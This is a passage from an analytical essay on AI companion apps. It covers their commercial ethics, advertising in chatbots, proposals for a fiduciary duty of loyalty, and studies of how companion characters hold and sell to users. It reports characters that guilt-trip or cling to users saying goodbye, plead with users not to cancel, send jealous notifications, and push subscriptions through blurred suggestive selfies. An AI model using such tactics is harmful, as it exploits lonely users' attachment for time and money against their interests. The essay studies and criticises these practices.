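In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild gave the name "emotional labour" to the work of managing one's own feelings to produce a display that an employer can sell. Her main example was Delta Air Lines flight attendants, whose trainers taught them to think of the cabin as their living room and the passengers as their guests. She distinguished surface acting, in which a worker puts on a smile, from deep acting, in which the worker tries to feel what the smile expresses.

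Hochschild worried mostly about the workers, who could lose touch with what they really felt. She tells of a passenger who asked a flight attendant why she wasn't smiling. The attendant got him to smile first, then told him to hold it for fifteen hours. Defenders of AI companions can answer this worry more easily, since no employee has to keep smiling. Passengers also generally know that friendliness is part of an attendant's job, and they enjoy it without concluding that she will miss them.

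Some paid relationships become friendships. Linda Price and Eric Arnould studied hairdressers and their clients for *Commercial Friendships* (1999), and found affection, confidences, loyalty and exchanges of gifts, much as in other friendships. Clients who had such a friendship were also more satisfied, more loyal and more willing to recommend the salon. So clients can accept paying a friend for a service, and a business can profit from the friendship without making it false.

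People seem to mind more when the friendship comes first and the selling later. In a survey of direct-selling agents, who often sell to people they know, published in 2007, the marketing researcher Kent Grayson found that friendship and business clashed more in friendships that had become business relationships than in business relationships that had become friendships. A client who grows fond of her hairdresser has known since the first visit that she is paying for a service. Someone whose old friend invites her for coffee and then brings out a catalogue may wonder whether the friend invited her in order to sell her something.

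Companion apps often offer affection at once in a free version, and the company asks for money after the user has become attached. A company could avoid this problem by charging from the first day, but it would presumably lose most of its customers.

The hairdresser comparison is too favorable to the apps in another way. A client pays for a haircut and the friendliness comes with it, so she can tell whether she got what she paid for. She can also believe, often correctly, that the hairdresser likes her. On a companion app, the friendliness is the whole purchase. Japan's host clubs are a closer match, since customers there pay high prices for drinks to get the attention of charming men. The clubs can legally sell that attention, but a 2025 amendment to the law that governs them forbids hosts to exploit a customer's romantic feelings to make her order more.

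### The comparison with therapists

Defenders' favourite comparison is with therapists, whose clients also pay for attention, confide deeply and often become attached. A therapist in private practice who charges by the session has a financial stake in prolonging the relationship, because they earn more from a client who never gets better. On incentives alone, some apps compare rather well, since a customer who buys Replika's lifetime plan and leaves the next day has cost the company almost nothing to serve.

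Therapists are restrained by professional duties. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists must end therapy when a client clearly no longer needs it or is not likely to benefit from it. They must keep confidences, within limits set by law, and may not have sex with a current client. A therapist who breaks such rules can lose their licence. Contact is also limited, often to an hour a week, and a good therapist does not take the client's side in every quarrel. Replika's website, by contrast, promised a companion "always here to listen and talk" and "always on your side", as Deseret News (2025) reported.

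Defenders of companion apps can fairly say that the apps sell company rather than treatment. Nobody expects a pub landlord to turn away regulars once they have made enough friends. But landlords still have duties to customers whose judgement is failing, and in England it is an offence for them to serve someone who is drunk. If companion apps are comparable to pubs, their providers can be held to a lower standard than therapists, but they still have some duty to vulnerable users.

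Therapists can also use artificial partners within set limits. Petrova (2026), in *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men*, describes a three-month programme in which men practised romantic skills in a guided simulation. Those who completed it reported feeling less lonely. The guidance may have helped as much as the software did, but the simulated partner was meant to prepare the men for a relationship with a human partner.

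A companion app could adopt some of these limits without becoming a clinical service. Chen and Hiniker suggest that a companion should accept a break-up gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy, and stop adding a follow-up question to every message. They observe that people in loving relationships leave each other room for a life outside the relationship. The comparison with paid carers would fit an app that worked this way much better.

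### Adult choice and its limits

Even if companions do less good than their users think, adults are normally free to spend their evenings and money on things other people consider foolish. People buy romantic novels and lottery tickets without having to prove that the purchase improves their lives. On this argument, Turkle has no authority over a man who finds simulated affection comforting, though she may find it empty.

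The argument is stronger because of who the customers are. In their Replika study, De Freitas and colleagues describe typical users as people who, among other things, have few offline friends, live in small towns or are going through hard times such as a death in the family. A restriction would hurt these people more than it would hurt someone with a busy social life. Muldoon and Parke, two of the industry's sharpest critics, accept that companions may offer cheap and accessible emotional support. In *Can AI make us less lonely?*, De Freitas argues that society is doing so badly on loneliness that it should keep an open mind about any tool that helps at all. A New York pilot of an AI chatbot with nearly 1,000 older adults reported a decline in loneliness. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told *Fortune* that such a chatbot has some value, though it can't replace the richness of human relationships.

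Some users defend these relationships publicly. The Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has more than 75,000 members. For *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) studied its posts, surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. Community members disliked the word "user" because they felt it belittled their relationships. Eight of the 13 interviewees volunteered that they were neurodivergent (they had ADHD or autism), and many called this a key reason why an AI companion suited them. Five of the interviewees had human partners, nearly all of whom knew about the AI. Marketing has not tricked these people into thinking that a program is a person. Most members of the Reddit community use ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design as a companion.

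However, the same people had reason to distrust the companies. They found a company's changes to its model more disruptive than disapproval from friends or the public, and some moved their companion to another platform to preserve it. Respecting their choices therefore seems to require some protection against the seller as well as against the regulator.

The argument from autonomy also doesn't justify the whole market. It barely applies to children, and *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a survey in which about one in five American high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. It also doesn't settle what people owe their partners. In a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic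 partner. Most of these users had not fully told their real partner about it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*. Their relationships also tended to be less stable, though this may be because people in unhappy relationships are more likely to turn to chatbots.

A customer's right to buy companionship does not give the company a right to sell it by any method. A woman whose Replika makes her feel wanted would lose something if companions were banned, but she would keep everything she came for if the ban covered only characters that plead with her not to cancel. Defenders who treat these restrictions as the same are using the customer's freedom to protect the company's freedom to sell however it likes.

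### What the companies say

The remaining claim is that people can sell simulated warmth honestly. The price would be clear from the start, customers would know that an AI was simulating the warmth, and the company would not use their attachment to get more money or time from them. Neither the evidence on loneliness nor the research on human service work rules out such a business, and lonely people could benefit from it.

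The companies' statements only partly fit this description. Replika's chief executive and investors told De Freitas and colleagues that people use the app because they are lonely and that it makes them feel less lonely. The first studies broadly support this over short periods. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also makes chatbots, has argued that people want more connection than they have and that chatbots could help. An honest service could make either claim, as long as it did not promise lasting relief.

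But Replika advertised itself in Apple's app store as being there "to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". The honest-service defence relies on customers knowing that this is untrue, or at least that nobody has good reason to believe it. A company that depends on customers doubting the claim shouldn't advertise it. Dropping it might not make the product less comforting, since the people who knew that Jessie was a program still felt better after talking to it.

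## The case that the wrong lies in a conflict of interest

On the middle view, a company may offer artificial warmth and charge for it, but may not use it to serve an interest that conflicts with the user's.

A conflict of interest exists when someone whom others rely on has another interest that could distort how they do the job. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has one, even if every patient needed the operation. The conflict is therefore a risk, and a company wrongs its users only when it acts on that conflict at their expense.

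Suppose a user tells her AI companion about a job interview, and the next evening the companion asks how it went. The company wants her to open the app, and she likes being asked. Now suppose the company notices that she answers such messages when she can't sleep, and starts sending them at one in the morning. The company's interest is the same, but it now conflicts with hers. Turkle would object to both messages, and a firm believer in adult choice might accept both.

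Someone has to decide what is in the user's interest, which is difficult because she may enjoy talking at one in the morning. A workable test is whether she would agree to the practice if the company described it to her. Companies seem able to offer comfort without practices that fail this test. Jessie relieved loneliness and had nothing to sell, and an audit of farewells found no manipulative ones in a wellness app.

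### Openness or loyalty

People who hold this view disagree about the remedy. Some want companies to be open about their motives, so that users can decide for themselves. Others want the law to ban particular practices or to impose a duty of loyalty, which would require a company to put users' interests ahead of its own.

For years, British financial advisers had to tell clients how much commission they would earn on a product. At the end of 2012 the regulator banned commission on new retail investment advice because it did not believe disclosure would remove the bias.

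Compared with a duty or a ban, disclosing the conflict of interest interferes less with adults who would accept it. Consumer research cited by Communicate, a marketing publication, suggests that about four in five users would accept advertising in exchange for free AI. But disclosure leaves the company's incentive in place, and users have to guard against a character they have grown fond of. Disclosure also would not stop a character from begging a customer not to cancel, which a duty or a ban could do.

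### Keeping advertising out of companionship

In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues for separating companionship from advertising. The argument draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, that each social setting has its own norms about who may learn what, and for what purpose. A hotel can reasonably monitor its booking bot to check that it gives guests the right information, but the same monitoring of a conversation with a companion, or with a bot that imitates a dead relative, breaks the norms of that setting.

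Figueroa argues that people talk to companions for reassurance or affection and interpret what they hear accordingly. If a user says she feels ugly and the companion sympathises and then recommends a face cream, the advertisement uses the signs of concern that made her open up. Even if every fact about the cream is correct, she is harmed because she has mistaken a sales pitch for part of a relationship, and she now has reason to doubt the sympathy too. Figueroa compares this with Joe Camel, the cartoon character that R.J. Reynolds used to sell cigarettes, and objects that the campaign hid a sales pitch inside children's entertainment. The Federal Trade Commission acted against the campaign in 1997.

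Agreeing to pay for an app doesn't mean agreeing to hear other companies' sales pitches from it, even if users know they are customers. A patient who pays a private doctor would still be shocked to learn that a drug company had paid the doctor to prescribe its drug.

The claim about what users expect is the weaker point, because Figueroa infers it from how companies market companions and how people talk to them, without surveying users. The argument is also partly a forecast, since Figueroa writes that companion apps have not yet fully built advertising into their conversations.

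Figueroa is not entirely clear about how much to ban. In the abstract, Figueroa targets "undisclosed promotional content", a problem that labelling would fix. Later, Figueroa proposes that the law keep advertising out of the dialogue and the character's speech altogether, so a label would not be enough. The European consumer rule that Figueroa relies on mainly concerns hidden commercial intent, so it better supports the narrower ban on undisclosed promotion.

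Even the broader ban might not cover Figueroa's main example. The researcher Claire Boine downloaded Replika and set it to friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, the character said it missed her and offered to send a selfie. The suggestive picture was blurred, and the app invited her to subscribe to see it clearly. Replika was selling its own subscription, so a rule against third-party advertisements would not have stopped it.

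### Influence that a label can't reach

Labels work best when there is a distinct advertisement to label. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, argue that AI allows companies to sell influence in forms that have no such boundary. They define the influence of an intervention π on the chance that a user ends up with product x as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

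where u stands for the user's preferences and c for the conversation. The first term is the probability with the intervention, and the second is the probability without it. If an assistant would recommend a certain running shoe in 12 of 100 similar conversations, and a payment from the manufacturer raises that to 30, the influence is 18 percentage points.

Qiu and Mei sort these interventions into four tiers:

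- **Product advertising:** the assistant mentions a particular product.
- **Content framing:** it makes a whole category more attractive. For example, it answers a question about tiredness by discussing vitamin deficiency rather than sleep, because supplement makers have paid.
- **Behavioural redirection:** it steers what the user does next, for instance by searching one travel site and never opening its rival.
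- **Preference shaping:** it gradually changes what the user wants over many conversations.

Commercial influence is trustworthy, on this view, only if it is ethically permissible and people can detect it, estimate its size and contest it. Each condition is harder to meet when the influence is less visible. For example, a user can be more skeptical of a shoe labelled "sponsored", but she can't adjust for advice about sleep that the assistant left out.

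Qiu and Mei don't think all commercial influence is bad, since people often want help finding things to buy. They also acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of companies shaping preferences in this way for money. But a companion app would be well suited to it, because it remembers users and talks to them for months. Disclosure is therefore a less complete remedy for companions than for shopping assistants. Even if a company disclosed that sponsors influence its character, users would not know which of their new tastes to question.

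### Information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, made the best-known proposal for a duty of loyalty in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act for another person's benefit, such as a lawyer or a trustee. Clients have to tell their lawyers sensitive things and usually can't judge the quality of the work, so the law expects more of a lawyer than of a party to an ordinary contract. Balkin argued that people depend on online companies in much the same way, because the companies encourage users to trust them and know a great deal about users who know little about the companies.

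Balkin proposed that companies that hold personal data should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's, and a company could still make money from advertising, but it could not use the trust it had invited from users against them. Balkin and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map service that calls a route the best one because a restaurant on the way has paid it to. Balkin also saw an advantage under American law. Courts let the state stop lawyers from misusing clients' secrets without treating this as censorship, and he thought the same reasoning could apply to these companies.

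Balkin wrote before modern companion apps, but they fit his description better than search engines do, because companion apps encourage users to confide in them and few search engines do.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Many large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that directors can't also be loyal to users if the company makes its money by holding users' attention and exploiting their data. Doctors want to earn money too, but their income doesn't normally depend on acting against their patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make the companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking up their power.

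Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must always stay within the law when they pursue profit. A statute could make the duty to users come first, just as safety laws already limit what a factory may do for its shareholders. If a business model conflicts with the duty, the company has to change the model, which is what Balkin wants. He also saw no reason lawmakers couldn't pursue competition law at the same time. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the duty as a rule against designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust the company.

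Balkin's reply deals with the legal objection, but the practical objection is harder to answer. A company under pressure to grow will read a vague duty as narrowly as it can, and outsiders see little of what happens inside the company. This problem matters less for an app that sells only flat subscriptions than for one that depends on advertising. Specific bans, such as one on pleading with customers who cancel, are easier to enforce. But companies can invent new methods faster than legislators can list them, so there is a case for having both a general duty and specific bans.

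### What happens when a law limits advertising

A ban on advertising also has drawbacks for users, because advertising can pay for free service. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models these drawbacks for an AI platform with no competitors. The platform offers a menu of plans and chooses the service quality, amount of advertising and price of each. Some users value quality more than others, but the platform can't tell which ones do.

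A user's benefit from a plan is

θq(1 − δα) − T

Here θ is how much she values quality, from 0 to 1, and q is the quality the platform supplies. The advertising load, α, runs from 0 to 1, and δ is the share of quality a full load destroys, perhaps because sponsored advice fits her needs less well or because she no longer trusts it. T is the price. Better service costs the platform more but makes the advertising more valuable.

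Without advertising, the platform in the model gives nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. It could offer them a decent cheap plan, but that would tempt premium subscribers to switch, and the platform would have to cut the premium price to keep them. Advertising income can make it worthwhile to serve some of these users, but the plans in the middle get worse. Premium subscribers then have a poorer alternative, so the platform can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

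Consumer surplus is the value that all users get from the service minus what they pay. Ji and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't rise steadily as a regulator tightens a cap on advertising. In this example, a full load of advertising reduces the service's quality by 90%. The surplus figures below are theirs, and the other columns follow from their equations.

| Limit on advertising | Quality supplied to the median user | Quality left after advertising | Price of the top ad-free plan | Consumer surplus |
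|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.032 |
| Cap at 78% of a full load | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.049 |
| Complete ban | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.042 |

With the 78% cap, the platform spends less on the median user, but she gets more than twice as much usable quality because advertising spoils less of it. The better cheap plans also force the platform to lower its premium price. If the regulator tightens the cap much further, advertising no longer pays for the cheap plans. The platform then cuts the quality of those plans until most of the bottom half of users get nothing, and consumer surplus falls. Consumer surplus rises again as the cap approaches zero, because those users can lose little more and the middle plans keep improving, but it stays below its level under the 78% cap.

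The pattern changes with other values. If some users get no useful service even with unlimited advertising, a slight cap makes consumers worse off in total, because it pushes a few more people into that group. Ji and colleagues chose the values to show what is possible and did not estimate them from a real platform.

The model also leaves out most of what worries Figueroa. In the model, users know how much the advertising spoils the service and choose their plans accordingly, so nobody mistakes a sales pitch for sympathy or stays because they have become attached. The model is a reason to be careful about banning all advertising, particularly for the sake of people who can't pay. It is a much weaker reason against banning advertisements in a companion's own voice, because the company could still sell labelled space elsewhere in the app.

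### What the companies have promised

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. The month before, it had promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertising would not influence answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that users would always have a way to avoid advertisements. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

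OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test of advertisements among logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI labelled the advertisements and separated them from the answers. It chose them based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements. It excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept advertisements away from subjects such as health and politics. Free users could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day.

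The business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that advertisements were available in 89 countries by 21 October. Some of the early limits have loosened. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that American advertisers could also reach people who were not logged in. In October OpenAI introduced visual advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). But in August OpenAI still limited advertisements to the free and Go plans, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), and the company continues to say that they don't affect answers.

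In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for a result such as a sale. This gives OpenAI less reason to prolong conversations than payment by the view would, but a greater stake in what users decide to buy. The promise of independent answers therefore matters more than the promise about time. OpenAI says its measures of trust have stayed strong, though its announcements give no figures. Trust would also stay high if users did not notice a change in the answers.

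OpenAI has accepted part of Figueroa's argument. Its *Ad policies* rule out advertisements in certain conversations that involve hardship or emotional vulnerability. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the advertising industry body NAI, quotes the policy as covering "emotionally reliant contexts". But the safeguards assess the conversation, which doesn't always show that the user treats the chatbot as a companion. If a woman who regards ChatGPT as her boyfriend asks what to cook tonight, the safeguards could allow a grocery advertisement under the answer.

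Among OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic has made the firmest promise. It has committed to keeping sponsored links, advertiser influence and unsolicited product placements out of Claude, according to Qiu and Mei, who collected companies' official positions as of May 2026. Google has committed to much less. It said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and it already sells ads around the AI summaries in its search engine. Perplexity, an AI search company, says that sellers can't pay to appear in its product listings.

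Microsoft puts advertisements below Copilot's answers and uses an "ad voice" to explain how the advertisements relate to the conversation, which is closer to what Figueroa fears. Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see elsewhere on its platforms, which a promise to keep advertisements out of the chat would not prevent.

Sellers can influence even an assistant without advertisements by writing web pages designed to win its recommendation. Qiu and Mei cite a test in which manipulated pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. A promise not to sell advertisements does not require a company to guard against this, though a duty of loyalty could.

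A company can also withdraw its promises. Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that the pressure to earn more could weaken the early safeguards, as she believes it did at Facebook. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) calls advertising a "structural conflict of interest" and argues that voluntary restraint by online platforms has repeatedly failed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* suggests that regulators ban paid influence over answers, require independent audits and make companies separate the staff who optimise advertising from those who shape the model's behaviour. With enough access, auditors could compare answers to the same questions with and without the advertising system to check for advertisers' influence.

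## Do companion apps use attachment to hold users and sell to them?

Whatever companies promise about advertising, they may still turn users' affection into extra time and money in other ways, as proponents of the conflict-of-interest view suppose. Researchers have run experiments on whether a character's words can keep people talking. The evidence on selling comes from audits, interviews and app store reviews, which are much better evidence of what apps do than of how it affects users.

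### Replies to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas and two colleagues tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. He told Karpas that they chose to study goodbyes because a goodbye is such a clear sign of what the user wants.

The researchers tested five popular companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai) and Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. It exchanged four messages with a character and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app. Two researchers separately judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they rarely disagreed.

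PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. Neither average measures how often real users meet these replies, because the conversations were artificial and each app counted equally, however many users it had. Many users also leave without saying goodbye; only about a quarter said it in a preliminary study of three apps, more often after longer conversations.

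The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, which they call "premature exit", makes users feel that they are leaving too soon. Few people would call it manipulation if a friend at a party said "You're leaving already?", but even if we ignore this tactic, about a quarter of the replies from the five companion apps used at least one of the others. In 50 of the 1,000 replies, the character held on to the user or suggested that they needed its permission to go. These replies came after four exchanges, so a new user could get one on the first day.

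### Whether the replies keep people talking

In May 2025 the same team tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people recruited online. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, the name also used in the loneliness experiments, and then had to send a goodbye message. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. People could then leave by clicking a button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Those who stayed received a little extra money, but they didn't know this in advance.

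The table compares the results with how often each tactic appeared in the audit. Some of the 374 manipulative replies in the audit used more than one tactic.

| Jessie's reply | Replies in the audit that used the tactic | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 58 | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 50 | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
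| Demands an answer | 74 | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 128 | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says it needs the user | 79 | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

After the neutral goodbye, at least three-quarters of people sent nothing more. The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who received it stayed about six times as long and sent about 16 times as many messages as those who received the neutral goodbye. The researchers' headline figure of 14 is the increase over the neutral goodbye. This reply added 82 seconds and three to four short messages. The times varied widely, so some people must have left almost at once while others stayed for minutes.

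The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and more than two-fifths were polite about it. One person whose arm Jessie had just grabbed offered to talk again after eight that evening. Others objected, especially to being held back.

People rated how angry, guilty or curious they felt after Jessie's reply, and how much they expected to enjoy continuing the chat. Those who felt angrier tended to write more but did not stay longer, which suggests that they stayed just long enough to complain. Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects, so it is hard to argue that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

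A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hook with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked equally well after both. It made people more curious (about 68 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 51) but did not change how much they expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers estimated that curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about a quarter of a message. That is a small part of an effect as large as the one in the first experiment, so something else must also have kept people there. One plausible cause is politeness, because it feels rude to leave when someone has just said they have one more thing to say, and users had to reply to find out what it was.

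The Harvard experiments show that a few words can delay people who are trying to leave. They do not show that attachment causes the delay, since the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most. Guilt might matter much more to someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year. Rauh and colleagues cite research in which people felt more distress at separation from AI designed to seek a relationship.

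The extra minute may be worth something to an app that sells advertisements or limits free messages, but much less to one that sells only flat subscriptions. The forceful replies may also drive users away, because people who read them in a further experiment were more likely to say they would leave the app.

### How the apps sell

Rauh and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin recorded a scripted walk-through of each of five apps in three stages. In the first, a researcher opened an account and created or chose a character. In the second, the researcher tried everything available without paying. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency, took out a subscription, explored the paid features and followed the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Two team members then separately reviewed each recording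 of the later stages and compared their findings.

They recorded 276 dark patterns. Some concerned information, such as a missing or misleading price. Others concerned how the screen presented choices, such as a large button to subscribe and a tiny "X" to decline. The rest fit neither description.

| App | Information | Choices | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
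| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

We can't judge which app is worst from the totals, because an app with more screens has more places to find a dark pattern, and a badly placed button counts as much as a hidden charge. The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276, often because they were unsure when ordinary marketing becomes manipulative.

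Much of what they found could appear in a fitness app or a mobile game. More than half of the patterns that concerned choices presented the options unequally, mostly through buttons. Linky placed its daily gift of currency on the subscription screen so that users would see the subscription offer each time they collected the gift. All five apps revealed the price of some features only after users had started using them. These practices may cost users money, but most would work just as well on people with no attachment to the character.

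Some of the selling depends on the relationship. Paradot told the user that the character was forming memories, and when the user tapped to see them, the app showed an offer to upgrade. That offer is harder to ignore for someone who cares about the character and wonders what it remembers about them. Linky, Paradot and Replika also give the relationship a level. Certain user actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

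Replika shows the character behind the prices on its subscription screen, and the character responds warmly when the user buys things for it. Users therefore see the friend they have been confiding in while they decide whether to pay.

The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's character asked, "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" HiWaifu's character made the user feel slightly guilty but then walked away, and Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. The researchers sent this message only once in each app, so the replies show what each app can produce but not how it usually responds.

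Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) offer a wider catalogue in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*. They collected hundreds of dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and social media, kept 37 that could apply to chatbots, and sorted them into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading information, loss of autonomy, false emotional connection, and pressure to spend. Some of the 37 come with examples from real products and others are only possibilities, so we can't tell from the catalogue how common the patterns are.

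One Replika advertisement said that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", with smaller text explaining that 10 million people had joined. When a user could not open one of Replika's blurred selfies, the character said that maybe one day "we'll upgrade to the pro version together". The word "we" presents a payment to the company as something the couple would do together, although only the user would pay.

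Joshi and colleagues also describe how companies could target users when they are vulnerable, for example by showing them an advertisement, but say they have no evidence of companies doing this.

### What users say about being sold to

Users' complaints suggest that the blurred picture was not an isolated case. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines Google Play reviews of Replika. The researchers used a language model to search 35,105 reviews for complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour, then checked the 1,040 it picked out and kept 800.

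In 93 of the 800 reviews, users described what the researchers call a "seductive marketing scheme", in which the character began a romantic or sexual conversation and the app then asked the user to subscribe to continue it. In 106 reviews, users complained that the character had sent unwanted pictures or asked users for pictures, and some said that a blurred picture came with an offer of the premium plan. One reviewer got such a picture by the seventh message, supposedly because the character "missed" them. Another, who had wanted a friend, received "romantic selfies" while upset about a boyfriend.

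Complaints about sexual behaviour never made up more than 3% of a month's reviews. The 93 complaints about the sales tactic were about one in 380 of the reviews searched. Reviews are a poor guide to how often it happened, though, because many annoyed users delete an app without reviewing it, and those who enjoyed the pictures had no reason to complain. The reviews also can't show how many people paid.

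Chen and Hiniker's interview study, published in September 2026, gives more detail on why users pay for companion apps and keep using them. They interviewed 16 participants for about an hour each, then gave each one a board with 13 prompts, such as a bedtime conversation, and asked for matching screenshots. Thirteen participants shared screenshots, choosing the conversations themselves.

One man told his companion on Kindroid that his family did not understand his autism. The companion replied that it was autistic too, and that its family had seemed to hate that. He said this helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. He had also tried to leave Kindroid, but the characters' moving faces drew him back. Someone who thinks companion apps sell an honest service would see a satisfied customer. Muldoon and Parke could reply that he values a shared experience the companion never had,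 and finds it hard to stop paying for it.

Another participant visited her boyfriend in his city and mentioned it to her companion on Character.AI. She then got phone notifications from the companion asking why she was with someone else and saying "I could be better". The link to money was more direct for the woman who used up her free messages quarrelling with her AI boyfriend. Because her app, BIMOBIMO, limits free messages each day, the company could profit from anything that kept her typing, including the quarrels, even if nobody planned them.

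Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. They conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly". Their interviews support the claim that companions cling to some users, but can't show why. Six of the 16 participants had dated general assistants, and some of those assistants clung to them too.

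### Designed, learned or copied

A character could plead with users for several reasons. Someone at the company may have written pleading into the hidden instructions that define its personality. The company may have trained the model on data about what keeps people chatting, and the model learned to plead without anyone asking for it. The pleading may also come from fiction in the model's training data, or from a character description that another user wrote.

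Joshi and colleagues say that dark patterns in chatbots can come from the model's behaviour without anyone intending to deceive. But they argue that the differences between platforms show that design choices often underlie these patterns.

The case for deliberate design is strongest for the parts of an app that a language model does not write. A model can produce "I miss you" by itself, but people have to build a screen that blurs a picture and asks for a subscription. They also have to set message limits, link levels to intimacy and show the character behind the prices. The designers of these features clearly intended to sell, though we can't know what they thought about lonely users.

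Replika's history shows that the company could also change the behaviour. According to *AI-induced sexual harassment*, complaints rose sharply around September 2022, when characters became able to send selfies. They peaked that December, when the company added erotic selfies of male characters, and fell after it restricted sexual features early in 2023. Media coverage may have affected the reviews, but most of it came after the peak.

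The same reviews contain evidence against the idea that the characters' advances were simply a way to sell upgrades. Some users had already paid for a sibling or mentor, and the character still made advances to them. One had chosen a brother specifically to avoid this. Others told the character to stop or marked its messages down, but the advances continued. Making advances to paying customers who had asked for something else would sell few upgrades and could lose subscriptions, so poor control of the model explains these cases better.

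Training on user feedback could explain both the advances and the lack of control. By August 2021, Replika was using its own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which it had adjusted using feedback from users. If enough users rewarded flirting, the model could have learned to flirt with everyone. One reviewer blamed other users for turning the AI into "a big pervert".

Chai provides the clearest public example of training for engagement. Its 2023 paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describes a system that scored possible replies by how likely they were to keep a user chatting and rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversations became up to 70% longer. Yet in the farewell audit, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells of the five companion apps. The audit came two years later and accessed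 Chai through a programming interface, so it may have tested a different system. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that training for engagement always makes chatbots plead with users to stay.

The mix of tactics also counts against the idea that companies have tuned their farewells to keep people talking. The most common tactic in the audit, telling users that they were leaving too soon, was one of the least effective in the experiment. The hook was more than twice as effective, measured by time, but appeared less than half as often. A company that had tested its farewells would presumably use the hook much more, especially since it did not make people more likely to say they would leave the app. The mix looks more like dialogue from novels and films, where people say "so soon?" more often than they leave a sentence hanging. This argument is only suggestive, because attached users might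 respond differently from strangers, and a company may care more about whether users return tomorrow than whether they stay another minute.

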